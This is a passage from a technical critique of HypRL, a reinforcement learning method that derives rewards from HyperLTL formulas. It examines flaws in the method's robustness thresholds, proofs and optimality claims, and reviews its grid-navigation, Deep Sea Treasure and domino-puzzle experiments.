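| The submarine is within its time limit $\delta$ | step < $\delta$ | $\delta$ − step |
| Two letters on the dominoes match | mismatch < 1 | 1 if equal, 0 if not |

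These scores are in different units, but "and" compares them directly. In the submarine task, the position requirements can score at most 1. The time limit scores at least 1 until step $\delta$, so it cannot lower the reward until the submarine has already missed it. Dividing $\delta-\text{step}$ by $\delta$ would make the time limit's score fall steadily from 1 to 0, but the designer would have one more decision to make.

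For the dominoes, a matching pair of letters scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, so a mismatch never produces a negative value. This score also gives no credit for a near miss. Robustness values are attractive mainly because a failing agent can use them to detect whether it is getting closer, and a score with only two levels gives it much less of this information.

The formula alone therefore does not determine the reward. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, 2026), the summary of a doctoral thesis, reports the related problem that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit how useful this kind of training is. HypRL's formulas define success precisely, but they do not specify how to rank one success, or one failure, against another.

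### Two agents that pass each other

HypRL's collision-avoidance task shows what a threshold can do. Two agents must reach their own goals without ever being in the same cell:

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\mathbf{F}(\text{agent 1 at goal 1})\wedge\mathbf{F}(\text{agent 2 at goal 2})\wedge\mathbf{G}(\text{agents in different cells}).$$

Suppose agent 1 walks along the bottom row from (0,0) to its goal at (2,0), while agent 2 walks the other way along the row above, from (2,1) to its goal at (0,1). They pass each other halfway, in adjacent cells.

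| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Best goal score so far, agent 1 | Best goal score so far, agent 2 | Worst separation score so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (2,1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2,0) | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, each agent is two moves from its goal, which scores $1-2=-1$. The agents are three moves apart, which scores $3-1=2$. The reward is the smallest of the three scores, which is −1. At step 1, each agent is one move from its goal and one move from the other agent, so all three scores are 0. At step 2, both agents have arrived and the goal scores rise to 1. The reward stays at 0 because "always" uses the lowest separation score so far, which was 0 at step 1.

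The agents have done everything the formula requires, in the fewest possible steps and without a collision, but the final robustness is only 0 because of the threshold in the distance condition. Hsu and colleagues read −distance < −1 as "not in the same location", but it means that the agents are more than one cell apart, so adjacent agents are exactly on the boundary.

Suppose both agents stop at step 1 and stay there, each of them one move short of its goal. Their rewards are −1, 0, 0, the same as for the agents that reach their goals, so learning from these rewards does not favor reaching the goals over stopping one move early.

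Now suppose there is a third row, and agent 2 takes a detour through it: (2,1), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,1). Agent 1 walks straight to its goal and waits. The agents are always at least three moves apart, and the rewards are −1, −1, −1, 0, 1. After that the pair earns 1 at every step, while the pair that took the direct route earns 0. In the DQN version of this task, an episode lasts 300 steps and $\gamma=1$, so the detour has a far higher return. This is only because the separation score rewards extra distance, which the formula does not require.

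A threshold between whole numbers removes the ambiguity. If "in the same cell" means a distance below 0.5, being at the goal scores 0.5 minus the distance, and separation scores the distance minus 0.5. Since distances on a grid are whole numbers, no score can be 0. The direct route then earns −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, and the agents that stop early earn −1.5, −0.5, −0.5, so the final reward is positive for success and negative for failure. The detour also ends at 0.5, because "and" limits it to the goal scores, so the reward no longer favors the detour.

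The wildfire task has the same boundary problem if "not in a burning cell" uses the distance that Hsu and colleagues chose for reaching a cell. Three plans that all satisfy the formula then have different robustness values:

| Firefighter | Medic | Both victims reached by | Robustness | With thresholds 0.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b-c-f-i, then waits | a-d-a-d-g-h-e-f | step 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
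| a-b-c-f-i-h-i | a-b-e-f-e-h-g | step 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a-d-e-f-i-f-c | a-d-g-d-e-f, then waits | step 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The plan in which the medic paces up and down gets the highest value, because the medic is never next to a burning cell. In the plan that Hsu and colleagues call optimal for the second set of shaped rewards, the medic reaches $f$ at step 5 while the neighbouring cell $c$ is still burning, and the value is 0. A designer might well want the medic to keep away from fires, but the formula does not require this. With thresholds of 0.5 for being in a cell and 2.5 for being in range, all three plans have a value of 0.5.

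## Does maximising that reward maximise the chance of satisfying the formula?

Maximising HypRL's reward does not always maximise the chance of satisfying the formula. Hsu and colleagues give proofs of two theorems that together would imply that it does, but the proofs have gaps. Some of the gaps are easy to close, but others are not, because the best policy for the reward can be a poor policy for the formula. The examples below are new unless they carry an author's name.

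### The two theorems and their proofs

In Theorem 2, Hsu and colleagues claim that an optimal neural network yields policies and Skolem functions that maximise the probability of satisfying the Skolemised formula. In Theorem 1, they claim that policies optimal for the Skolemised formula are also optimal for the original one. If both theorems hold, maximising the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the original formula.

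The proof of Theorem 1 has four steps:

1. Take policies that maximise, for every step $k$, the probability that the robustness of the zipped traces up to $k$ converges to its highest value, $\rho_{\max}$.
2. Assign each "for all" variable the trace that its policy has produced up to $k$. Assign each "there is" variable the trace that its Skolem function returns for those traces.
3. This assignment maximises the probability of satisfying the formula up to step $k$, and the same holds at $k+1$ and at every later step.
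4. Convergence to $\rho_{\max}$ means that the traces satisfy the body of the formula, so the policies also maximise the probability of satisfying the original formula.

The policies assumed in step 1 may not exist. Suppose a shortcut takes a robot to its goal in one move half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck, while a longer route always gets it there in three moves. The shortcut gives the best chance of success within one move, but the longer route gives the best chance within three, so no policy is best at every time step. Considering only the last time step of the episode avoids this problem.

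Step 4 is also wrong, because any positive robustness value means success, not only $\rho_{\max}$. If a safe route always scores 1, and a risky one scores 2 half the time and −1 otherwise, the risky route is more likely to reach the top score but less likely to satisfy the formula. Replacing "converges to $\rho_{\max}$" with "is positive" fixes this. After these two changes, Theorem 1 follows from the logical equivalence between a formula and its Skolemised form, as long as the agents can carry out the Skolem functions. In some tasks they cannot, as a coin-toss example below shows.

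The proof of Theorem 2 starts from Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state it led to. In a discounted MDP, some policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state and action. If $V(s')$ is the expected return from state $s'$ onwards, then

$$\max\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big]=R(s,a)+\gamma\max\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

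This is correct, because $R(s,a)$ scores only what has already happened. Hsu and colleagues then replace the whole future return $V(s')$ with the next reward alone, and call the result an optimal one-step look-ahead. But the action with the best next reward can have a lower return than another action. In the task with two agents that pass each other, the direct route earns 0 at step 1 and the detour earns −1, but under the paper's thresholds the detour earns far more over 300 steps. The replacement is unnecessary for the proof, since standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise the whole return.

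Hsu and colleagues then invoke a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953, because the robustness rules consist of minima and maxima. Minimax theorems concern two opponents, one trying to raise a quantity and the other trying to lower it, and give conditions under which it makes no difference who commits first. Hsu and colleagues argue that if each path allows for the worst the other paths could do, the resulting policies are jointly optimal. But the minima and maxima in the robustness rules range over parts of the formula and over time steps, not over the choices of opponents. HypRL's agents also share one reward, and planning for the worst can stop them from cooperating. For example, a medic who assumes that the firefighter will never reach $f$ has no reason to wait for the fire there to go out.

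The proof ends with the false conclusion that maximising expected robustness also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

### A higher average with fewer successes

Suppose a robot must end up within one metre of its goal, and its score is 1 minus its final distance from the goal in metres. Under policy A, it stops exactly at the goal in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it slides down a slope and ends up 11 metres away. Under policy B, it stops exactly at the goal in half the runs and 1.5 metres short in the rest.

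| Policy | Score on success | Score on failure | Probability of success | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

B has the higher expected robustness, but A is far more likely to satisfy the formula. Missing by half a metre violates the formula just as missing by ten metres does, but the larger miss lowers the average robustness more. Rafieioskouei and colleagues also treat maximising expected robustness and maximising the probability of satisfaction as the same objective in their proofs for HyPOLE.

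A high average does guarantee something. If the robustness of a complete run never exceeds $M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho]\le M\cdot\Pr[\rho>0],\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Pr[\rho>0]\ge\mathbb{E}[\rho]/M.$$

A policy with an average of 0.95 out of a possible 1 therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time. For policy B the bound is only 0.25, and for policy A it gives no information.

Many of HypRL's tasks may involve little chance, which is its best defence on this point. Hsu and colleagues define policies as deterministic, so if every move on the grid also has only one possible result, each choice of policies produces exactly one run per agent and there is nothing to average. The policies with the highest final robustness then satisfy the formula if any policies achieve a positive score. However, this defence covers only the robustness of the complete run, and HypRL's return includes more than that.

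### Adding up the scores of unfinished runs

HypRL adds up the robustness of every prefix of the run, so the return also depends on *when* the agents meet the requirement. Take an episode with rewards at steps 1 to 10, and a task that scores −1 until the agent has completed it and 1 from then on. A quick plan completes it at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never does. A slow plan always completes it at step 9. Without discounting, the expected returns are

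$$\text{quick: }0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2,\qquad\text{slow: }-8+2=-6.$$

The expected robustness of the complete run is 0.2 for the quick plan and 1 for the slow one, so the wrong ranking comes entirely from adding up the values of the prefixes. Hsu and colleagues recommend a lower discount factor for short-term tasks, which gives the early prefixes even more weight.

With "always", the plan with the highest total reward can break the formula even in a deterministic environment. For example, the wildfire rule requires the agents to stay fewer than three cells apart, and the score at each step is 3 minus their distance. Suppose the map allows only two plans. In the first, the agents stay two cells apart for all ten steps and earn 1 each time, for a total of 10. In the second, they travel together for eight steps, are two cells apart at step 9, and break the rule at step 10 by ending up four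 cells apart. They earn 3 for each of the first eight steps, then 1, then −1, for a total of 24.

A preference for speed is often useful. If every plan under consideration is sure to succeed, summing over the prefixes favours the fast ones, which the formula alone does not. The sum becomes a problem when the learner can trade some probability of success for speed or for a wider margin along the way.

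The sparse reward that Jothimurugan and colleagues describe, 1 at the end for success and 0 for failure, avoids both the problem with averages and the problem with prefixes. One can add feedback at every step to it without changing which policies are optimal. Let $\rho_k$ be the robustness of the run up to step $k$, let $H$ be the last step, and set $\gamma=1$. The rewards are

$$r_k=\rho_k-\rho_{k-1}\ \text{ for }k<H,\qquad r_H=\mathbf{1}[\text{formula satisfied}]-\rho_{H-1}.$$

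When we add up the rewards, every robustness value cancels except the first, so the return is $\mathbf{1}[\text{formula satisfied}]-\rho_0$. Every episode starts in the same state, so $\rho_0$ is a constant, and the expected return is the probability of satisfying the formula minus $\rho_0$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this technique *potential-based shaping*.

In the earlier example of two agents that pass each other, with the threshold of 0.5, the direct route has robustness values −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so its rewards are 1 and 1.5. Agents that stop one move early have values −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so their rewards are 1 and 0.5. Both pairs get the same reward for the first move, and their totals differ by exactly 1, the value of success. Hsu and colleagues do not test a reward of this kind.

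### Rewards that depend on the past

Bellman's argument requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but HypRL's reward does not. Hsu and colleagues define a policy as a function of the whole path so far, but their policy for a "for all" variable passes only the current state to the network.

Without memory, a policy may be unable to complete even a simple task reliably. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with three cells and has three moves in which to visit both ends. With memory, it can go left, back to the middle and then right, and always succeed. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current cell sends the robot the same way both times it is in the middle, so it visits the same end twice and always fails. If the policy instead chooses randomly, going left from the middle with probability $p$ each time, the robot succeeds with probability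 $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

The remedy is to add the missing facts to the state. For a formula whose temporal operators apply only to conditions on single steps, a few running scores are enough:

- For each "eventually", store the best score so far.
- For each "always", store the worst score so far.
- For each "until", store the worst score so far of the left-hand side and the best score so far of the whole "until" formula.

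The wildfire formula has five "eventually", one "always" and three "until" requirements, so it needs twelve numbers. The learner can compute the reward from these numbers and the agents' new positions. It should also see the step number, because the best action may depend on how much time is left. With these additions, Bellman's argument applies.

### Which runs does "for all" cover?

HypRL's "for all" covers only the runs of the learned policy, and training shapes that policy to make the formula easy to satisfy.

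Hsu and colleagues describe the domino task's specification as requiring that every partial match, a row whose top and bottom agree up to the end of the shorter one, can be extended to a full match. This is false for the three dominoes in Finkbeiner and Hahn's example, a/baa, ab/aa and bba/bb. Placing the third, second, first and first in a row gives the partial match "bbaabaa" on top and "bbaabaabaa" below. To extend it, the next top word would have to match the start of the extra "baa" on the bottom, and none of "a", "ab" and "bba" does. A learner can still succeed every time by always placing the third, second, third and first, which is a full match. That solves the puzzle but does not show that every partial match extends to a solution.

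The cooperative reading is appropriate if the designer controls all the agents. If the firefighter is a person, the medic has to cope with whatever that person does, and the two problems are

$$\text{cooperative: }\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\Pr[\psi],\qquad\text{uncontrolled firefighter: }\max_{\pi_2}\min_{\pi_1}\Pr[\psi].$$

HypRL addresses the first. A medic trained that way may never have met a firefighter who takes an awkward route.

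A different problem arises when both variables should refer to the *same* policy, as in most security requirements, because HypRL learns a separate policy for each variable. On the printing machine, opacity requires every run to have a counterpart with the opposite secret and the same output. Suppose the policy for $\tau_1$ prints the secret and the policy for $\tau_2$ prints the opposite bit. Each run of the first policy, written as (secret, output), then has a counterpart among the runs of the second: (0,0) matches (1,0), and (1,1) matches (0,1). The pair of policies is optimal for the formula, but deploying the first policy reveals the secret completely, because that policy never produces the matching runs itself.

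Ruling this out means requiring both variables to use the same policy. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) extends a logic for multi-agent systems so that a formula can require several agents to follow the same strategy. In a learning system, the simplest counterpart is to use the same network for both variables.

In their problem statement, Rafieioskouei and colleagues draw a set of runs for each variable, which can also change which policies count as best. Suppose a medic must turn the same way as a firefighter, and compare two pairs of policies. In the careful pair, both agents try to turn left, but wind pushes the firefighter right in 5% of runs. In the careless pair, each agent takes a route where the wind is equally likely to turn it left or right.

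| Pair | One run each | Twenty runs each, "for all, there is" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Careless | 0.50 | more than 0.99999 |

With twenty runs each, the careful pair fails if the wind pushes the firefighter right even once, because no medic run goes right. The careless pair almost always has medic runs in both directions, so each firefighter run can be matched with a medic run that goes the same way. HyPOLE calculates its reward from one joint run, so training favours the careful pair. That is the sensible choice, but the definition in HyPOLE's problem statement favours the careless pair.

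### Witnesses that need to see the future

Suppose agent B's first turn must match agent A's second turn, and a fair coin toss in the environment decides A's second turn. If $a$ and $b$ mean that A and B turn left, the requirement is

$$\forall\tau_A.\exists\tau_B.\;b_{\tau_B}\leftrightarrow\mathbf{X}\,a_{\tau_A}.$$

For every run of A there is a suitable run of B, so the formula is true. The Skolem function maps A's second turn to a run of B that begins with the same turn. But B has to move before the coin toss, so no policy for B can succeed more than half the time.

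This example shows that two problems Hsu and colleagues treat as one are different. In their original problem, B's run comes from a policy, and the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula is 0.5. After Skolemisation, they look for a function from A's complete traces to B's traces, and the highest possible probability is 1. Theorem 1 can therefore hold only if the Skolem functions are limited to what B can know when it acts. HypRL's training imposes this limit by giving B's network only the part of A's trace that already exists.

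Researchers in verification know this gap well, because it is also what makes the game version of model checking incomplete. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, use a system that can produce every sequence of true and false values for $a$, and the formula

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\mathbf{G}(a_{\tau_2}\leftrightarrow\mathbf{X}\,a_{\tau_1}).$$

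At every step, the second trace must match what the first trace does one step later. The formula is true, but the player who builds $\tau_2$ loses the game, because the opponent can wait for each move and then do the opposite. If the opponent's moves were fair coin tosses, the player would match $n$ in a row with probability $2^{-n}$.

Beutner and Finkbeiner solve this with a *prophecy*, a hint about the future of $\tau_1$. Here the player needs only one bit per step, indicating whether $a$ will be true on $\tau_1$ at the next step. With this bit, the player always wins. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that finitely many prophecies suffice for every finite system and every formula with "for all" quantifiers followed by "there is" quantifiers. The player who receives them has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

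They also construct the prophecies, using an automaton that tracks how much of the formula's body the two traces have satisfied. For each state of this automaton and each state the player could move to, there is a prophecy that is true if the opponent's future trace still has a partner starting from there. The player moves to any state whose prophecy is true. Their tool, HyPro, builds these prophecies automatically but can handle only small systems. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) extends the method to formulas with any pattern of quantifiers. Suitable prophecies and the winning strategies that use them then form a proof that others can easily check.

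A prophecy helps to prove that a witness exists, but a robot cannot consult one. A learned policy may be able to do without it, depending on the source of the uncertainty. If A's policy is deterministic and fixes its second turn, B can learn to anticipate that turn during training. A could also signal its intention, or B could wait. B can do no better than guess only when the turn is random and B must act before the outcome is known.

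The logic HyperATL\* can express the difference between a witness that exists and one that an agent can produce. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *HyperATL\**, add a quantifier $\langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle\pi.\,\varphi$, which means that the agents in $A$ have a strategy such that every resulting path $\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$. Square brackets around several quantifiers mean that the paths unfold at the same time:

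- $\forall\pi.\exists\pi'.\,\varphi$ allows one to choose $\pi'$ after seeing all of $\pi$.
- $[\forall\pi.\exists\pi']\,\varphi$ requires a strategy that builds $\pi'$ step by step alongside $\pi$.

The bracketed formula implies the ordinary one, because a strategy that works without knowledge of the future also works with it. The converse fails, as in the coin toss example.

Beutner and Finkbeiner use a scheduler to show why this matters for security. The scheduler has to choose between two subprograms before it sees the next secret input. One leaks information unless the input is even, and the other leaks unless it is odd. This system satisfies generalised noninterference, because for any complete sequence of inputs some schedule always picks the right subprogram. But a real scheduler cannot know the inputs in advance, so it cannot prevent leaks. The system therefore fails Beutner and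 Finkbeiner's stricter requirement, which is that some scheduling strategy must produce the required outputs whatever secrets arrive later.

HyperATL\* can also give the witness limited lookahead. If the system that produces $\pi'$ starts $n$ steps late, the strategy can use $n$ more steps of $\pi$ for each choice, and the formula shifts the comparison by $n$ steps to compensate. For a robot, this corresponds to being allowed to wait $n$ steps before starting.

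These formulas require success against every possible future, whereas a high probability of success would be enough for a learner. Checking them also requires a known system, and each additional strategic quantifier can increase the computation needed doubly exponentially. HyperATL\* also cannot express that there is a policy whose whole set of runs satisfies a hyperproperty. Beutner and Finkbeiner exclude such statements because checking them would include the realizability problem for hyperproperties, which is undecidable. Hsu and colleagues mention HyperATL\* as a way to specify goals for teams, but HypRL takes HyperLTL formulas.

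### What a learner can guarantee from samples

A reward that matches the formula perfectly still does not guarantee that a learner will find a good policy within a known number of samples. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) settles when such a guarantee is possible for LTL on infinite runs. It uses the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) standard. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above 0, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

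Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "$a$ is true now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually $a$" and "always $a$" are not, because a later step may still satisfy the first or violate the second.

The proof builds on the earlier two-door example, using pairs of environments. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The probability that the learner has seen the goal or the dead end after $N$ tries is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 1% for $p=10^{-6}$ and $N=10{,}000$. The result holds even if the learner can try any action in any state at will and use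 policies with memory. At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved a narrower version, for reaching a goal and for avoiding a danger, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several kinds, including a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If the learner knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, then after 300 tries it can tell which action is which with probability 0.95.

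Finite episodes instead limit how much a wrong choice matters. If the agent has only 300 steps and $p=10^{-6}$, even the right action reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.0003. The learner still cannot tell the two actions apart, but choosing the wrong one lowers that probability by at most about 0.0003. In general, a large enough sample will reveal any difference large enough to matter within the episode. With HypRL's fixed-length episodes, the reward of 1 or 0 at the end and a state that includes the necessary history, a PAC guarantee is therefore possible for the probability that one sampled tuple of traces satisfies the formula.

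HypRL doesn't have this guarantee, because it maximises a different reward and uses algorithms such as DQN and PPO, which train neural networks and may not find the optimum. But one can still test how often a trained policy satisfies the formula, which requires no guarantee about the training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 independent test episodes are enough to estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

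## How well did it work where agents see the whole environment?

In most of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with HypRL reached their goals sooner or collected more than agents trained with hand-made rewards. But the hand-made rewards were weak baselines, and the HypRL agents did not always obey the safety rules in their formulas.

Hsu and colleagues trained on an Apple M1 Max, a laptop processor, and report averages over ten runs for nearly every test:

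| Task | Learning algorithm | Training episodes | Hand-made rewards tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, first test | CQ-learning | 1,000 | comparison with a shield instead |
| Grid navigation, second test | DQN | 200 or 300 | 5 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | PPO and DQN | 500 and 1,000 | 1, from earlier work |
| Domino puzzle | DQN | 1,000 | 4 |
| Wildfire rescue | PPO | 5,000 | 2 |
| Sharing a resource | PPO | 500 | 4 |

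Hsu and colleagues say that where they designed the rewards themselves, they report the best one. They had fewer distinct rewards to choose from than the table suggests, because three of the five for grid navigation differ only by a positive constant factor, which does not change which policies are best. These three give 10, 2 or 20 points when both agents are at their goals and half as many when only one is, and they deduct that smaller amount for a collision.

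### Two agents on four maps

The first task is the collision-avoidance task described earlier. The four maps, ISR, Pentagon, SUNY and MIT, come from previous research on coordination. The formula compares positions only at whole steps, so it allows two agents in neighbouring cells to swap places in one move, even though real robots would crash doing this.

One comparison is with a *shield*, a filter between the agents and the environment. Before each move, the shield checks whether the chosen actions would break a safety rule or make breaking it unavoidable later. If so, it substitutes safe actions, for example by making one agent wait. The designer has to know which moves are dangerous and build the shield in advance, but it prevents collisions even during training, whereas a HypRL learner has to experience collisions to learn to avoid them.

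Hsu and colleagues compare plain CQ-learning, CQ-learning with a shield that Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues published in 2021, and CQ-learning with HypRL's reward. On their NeurIPS poster, Hsu and colleagues add results for three agents. The table gives average steps to the goals and average collisions, with standard errors. It has no collision column for CQ-learning with the shield because that method had no collisions on any map.

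| Map | Agents | Steps, plain CQ-learning | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, plain CQ-learning | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 2 | 27.95 ± 7.4 | 17.40 ± 2.2 | 7.58 ± 0.3 | 0.19 ± 0.1 | 0.25 ± 0.2 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 36.46 ± 7.7 | 75.20 ± 12.6 | 11.90 ± 4.6 | 0.28 ± 0.1 | 0.53 ± 0.5 |
| SUNY | 2 | 11.99 ± 0.5 | 11.50 ± 0.3 | 12.48 ± 0.6 | 0.01 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| MIT | 2 | 41.28 ± 8.5 | 33.46 ± 3.4 | 23.20 ± 0.5 | 0.20 ± 0.1 | 0 |
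| ISR | 3 | 98.79 ± 0.8 | out of steps | 74.18 ± 5.1 | 12.68 ± 3.8 | 7.78 ± 1.0 |
| Pentagon | 3 | 97.15 ± 2.4 | out of steps | 78.82 ± 1.7 | 16.46 ± 7.2 | 10.92 ± 1.4 |
| SUNY | 3 | 84.89 ± 7.9 | 82.35 ± 4.1 | 44.95 ± 8.3 | 0.63 ± 0.2 | 0.71 ± 0.4 |
| MIT | 3 | 96.96 ± 1.8 | out of steps | 71.53 ± 7.7 | 2.83 ± 1.3 | 1.58 ± 0.7 |

HypRL's clearest success with two agents was on the MIT map, where it had no collisions and needed about ten fewer steps than the shield. On SUNY, all three methods did about equally well. On ISR and Pentagon, HypRL was by far the fastest but had the most collisions, even more than plain CQ-learning, which does not use the formula. Hsu and colleagues call these collision rates low, but the formula forbids every collision, and the shield had none.

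The averages on those two maps are uncertain. On Pentagon, the standard error of HypRL's collision count is almost as large as the average, which is possible only if most of the collisions came from a single training run. So training probably produced a safe policy most of the time and a bad one occasionally. An average of 0.53 collisions also means at least 47% of the evaluations had none.

Three agents trained with HypRL collided about 8 times per evaluation on ISR and 11 times on Pentagon. That is fewer than with plain CQ-learning, but too many to say the policies avoid collisions. Agents with the shield never collided but failed to reach their goals on three maps. Hsu and colleagues did not test HypRL's reward together with a shield. Combining them would rule out collisions and might keep some of HypRL's speed, although the shield doubled the number of steps CQ-learning needed on Pentagon.

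The second test uses DQN instead, with episodes of 300 steps. On all four maps, agents trained with HypRL learned to avoid collisions sooner than agents trained with the reward of 10, 5 and −5, and reached both goals more often in the same number of episodes.

That hand-made reward does not measure whether an agent is getting closer to its goal, while HypRL computes its reward from the distance to the goal at every step. The experiment therefore changes both where the reward comes from and how much feedback it gives. A hand-made reward that included the distance would separate these two effects, but none of the five included it. The same doubt applies to the wildfire task, where the hand-made rewards give points only for extinguishing fires and rescuing victims.

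### One submarine as two agents

Deep Sea Treasure was originally a task for one submarine with two aims, finding treasure and saving time. Hsu and colleagues split it between a collector, $\tau_1$, and a driver, $\tau_2$:

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\mathbf{F}\big(T1_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{F}(T2_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{F}(T3_{\tau_1}\dots))\big)\wedge\mathbf{G}(\text{step}_{\tau_2}<\delta)\wedge\mathbf{G}(|\text{pos}_{\tau_1}-\text{pos}_{\tau_2}|<1).$$

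The collector must visit the treasures in order, the driver must stay within the time limit $\delta$, and the two must be in the same cell at every step.

The baseline is an established reward for this benchmark. To make the comparison fair, Hsu and colleagues deduct 10 points from it whenever the two agents separate.

| Method | Treasure, 500 episodes | Per step | Treasure, 1,000 episodes | Per step |
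|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.31 ± 1.2 | 0.17 | 3.22 ± 0.8 | 0.12 |
| PPO with HypRL | 22.93 ± 2.2 | 0.91 | 23.97 ± 2.2 | 1.12 |
| DQN | 1.08 ± 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 ± 0.2 | 0.02 |
| DQN with HypRL | 4.12 ± 1.4 | 0.14 | 4.43 ± 0.8 | 0.21 |

HypRL collected three to seven times as much treasure as the baseline. The baseline may have done worse partly because the submarine was split in two, a difficulty the original task doesn't have. Each half has four moves, and away from the walls only four of the sixteen combinations keep the halves together. An untrained learner therefore separates them on about three moves out of four, losing 10 points each time. The natural comparison would be ordinary PPO controlling one undivided submarine, but Hsu and colleagues don't report how much treasure it collects.

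The appendix adds a second measure, the average number of steps needed to accumulate a given amount of treasure:

| Method | Episodes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 500 | 199.0 | 218.7 | 244.9 | 247.9 | 253.2 | 268.0 |
| PPO with HypRL | 500 | 13.3 | 29.7 | 39.1 | 49.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| PPO with HypRL | 1,000 | 55.4 | 106.9 | 126.3 | 141.1 | 153.5 | 183.5 |
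| DQN | 500 | 832.1 | 897.5 | 916.4 | 917.6 | 917.9 | 926.3 |
| DQN with HypRL | 500 | 114.6 | 115.6 | 116.6 | 117.6 | 148.7 | 155.4 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 893.4 | 953.3 | 992.1 | 992.1 | 996.1 | 997.2 |
| DQN with HypRL | 1,000 | 303.6 | 319.1 | 335.2 | 335.2 | 337.2 | 339.9 |

After 1,000 episodes, plain PPO was more than four times as fast as PPO with HypRL at every level. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this exception but do not explain it. HypRL also became slower with more training, under both algorithms and at every level, though its totals in the main measure rose slightly.

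The two measures are hard to reconcile. After 1,000 episodes, plain PPO collects 3.22 on average in the first table, but in the second it accumulates 30 within 40 steps. The second table's caption mentions ten evaluations but not ten training runs, so each row may describe a single trained policy, and plain PPO's speed could be due to one lucky run. Neither measure shows how often the submarine met its time limit.

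### The domino puzzle

Post's correspondence problem, which Finkbeiner and Hahn used to prove that satisfiability is undecidable, becomes a learning task if each action places a domino. The state is the pair of words built so far, and both start empty. The agents know the dominoes only by their labels. The formula is

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\text{SemiMatch}(\tau_1)\;\mathbf{U}\;\big(\text{Extend}(\tau_1,\tau_2)\wedge\text{Match}(\tau_2)\big).$$

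$\text{SemiMatch}$ means that $\tau_1$ is a partial match, $\text{Extend}$ means that $\tau_2$ continues $\tau_1$, and $\text{Match}$ means that the two words of $\tau_2$ are equal. Unlike Finkbeiner and Hahn's formula, this one need not ensure that every domino comes from the puzzle, because the agents have no others to place.

Hsu and colleagues trained DQN on one set of five dominoes and one of six, and HypRL found more matches than the best hand-made reward on both. The totals on the poster stay below roughly 350 matches in 1,000 training episodes.

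The hand-made rewards give points when letters in the same position agree and deduct points when they do not. With six dominoes, rewards of 1 and −1 produced some matches, while rewards of 10 and −10 produced none. Both versions rank all policies identically, so the difference in results must come from chance or from DQN's sensitivity to reward size. That sensitivity could also explain some of HypRL's advantage, because its scores here are 1 and 0.

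The experiment does not show that HypRL can handle undecidable problems like this one, although Hsu and colleagues say so in their conclusion. No algorithm can tell, for every set of dominoes, whether the set has a match, and Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that this is true even for sets of five. But if a particular set has a match, a computer can in principle find it by trying all rows of one domino, then all rows of two, and so on. A set of five dominoes gives 19,530 rows of up to six dominoes, and a set of six gives 55,986, which a computer can check almost instantly.

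The hard part is recognising sets of dominoes that have no match, because the search for one never ends. HypRL cannot recognise them either, since failing to find a match in 1,000 episodes does not prove that there is none. The results show that HypRL's reward helped DQN find a match in two puzzles that have one. They do not show whether HypRL could solve a new puzzle without retraining, because it was trained and tested on the same dominoes. Hsu and colleagues do not compare it with a simple search.

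### The wildfire rescue

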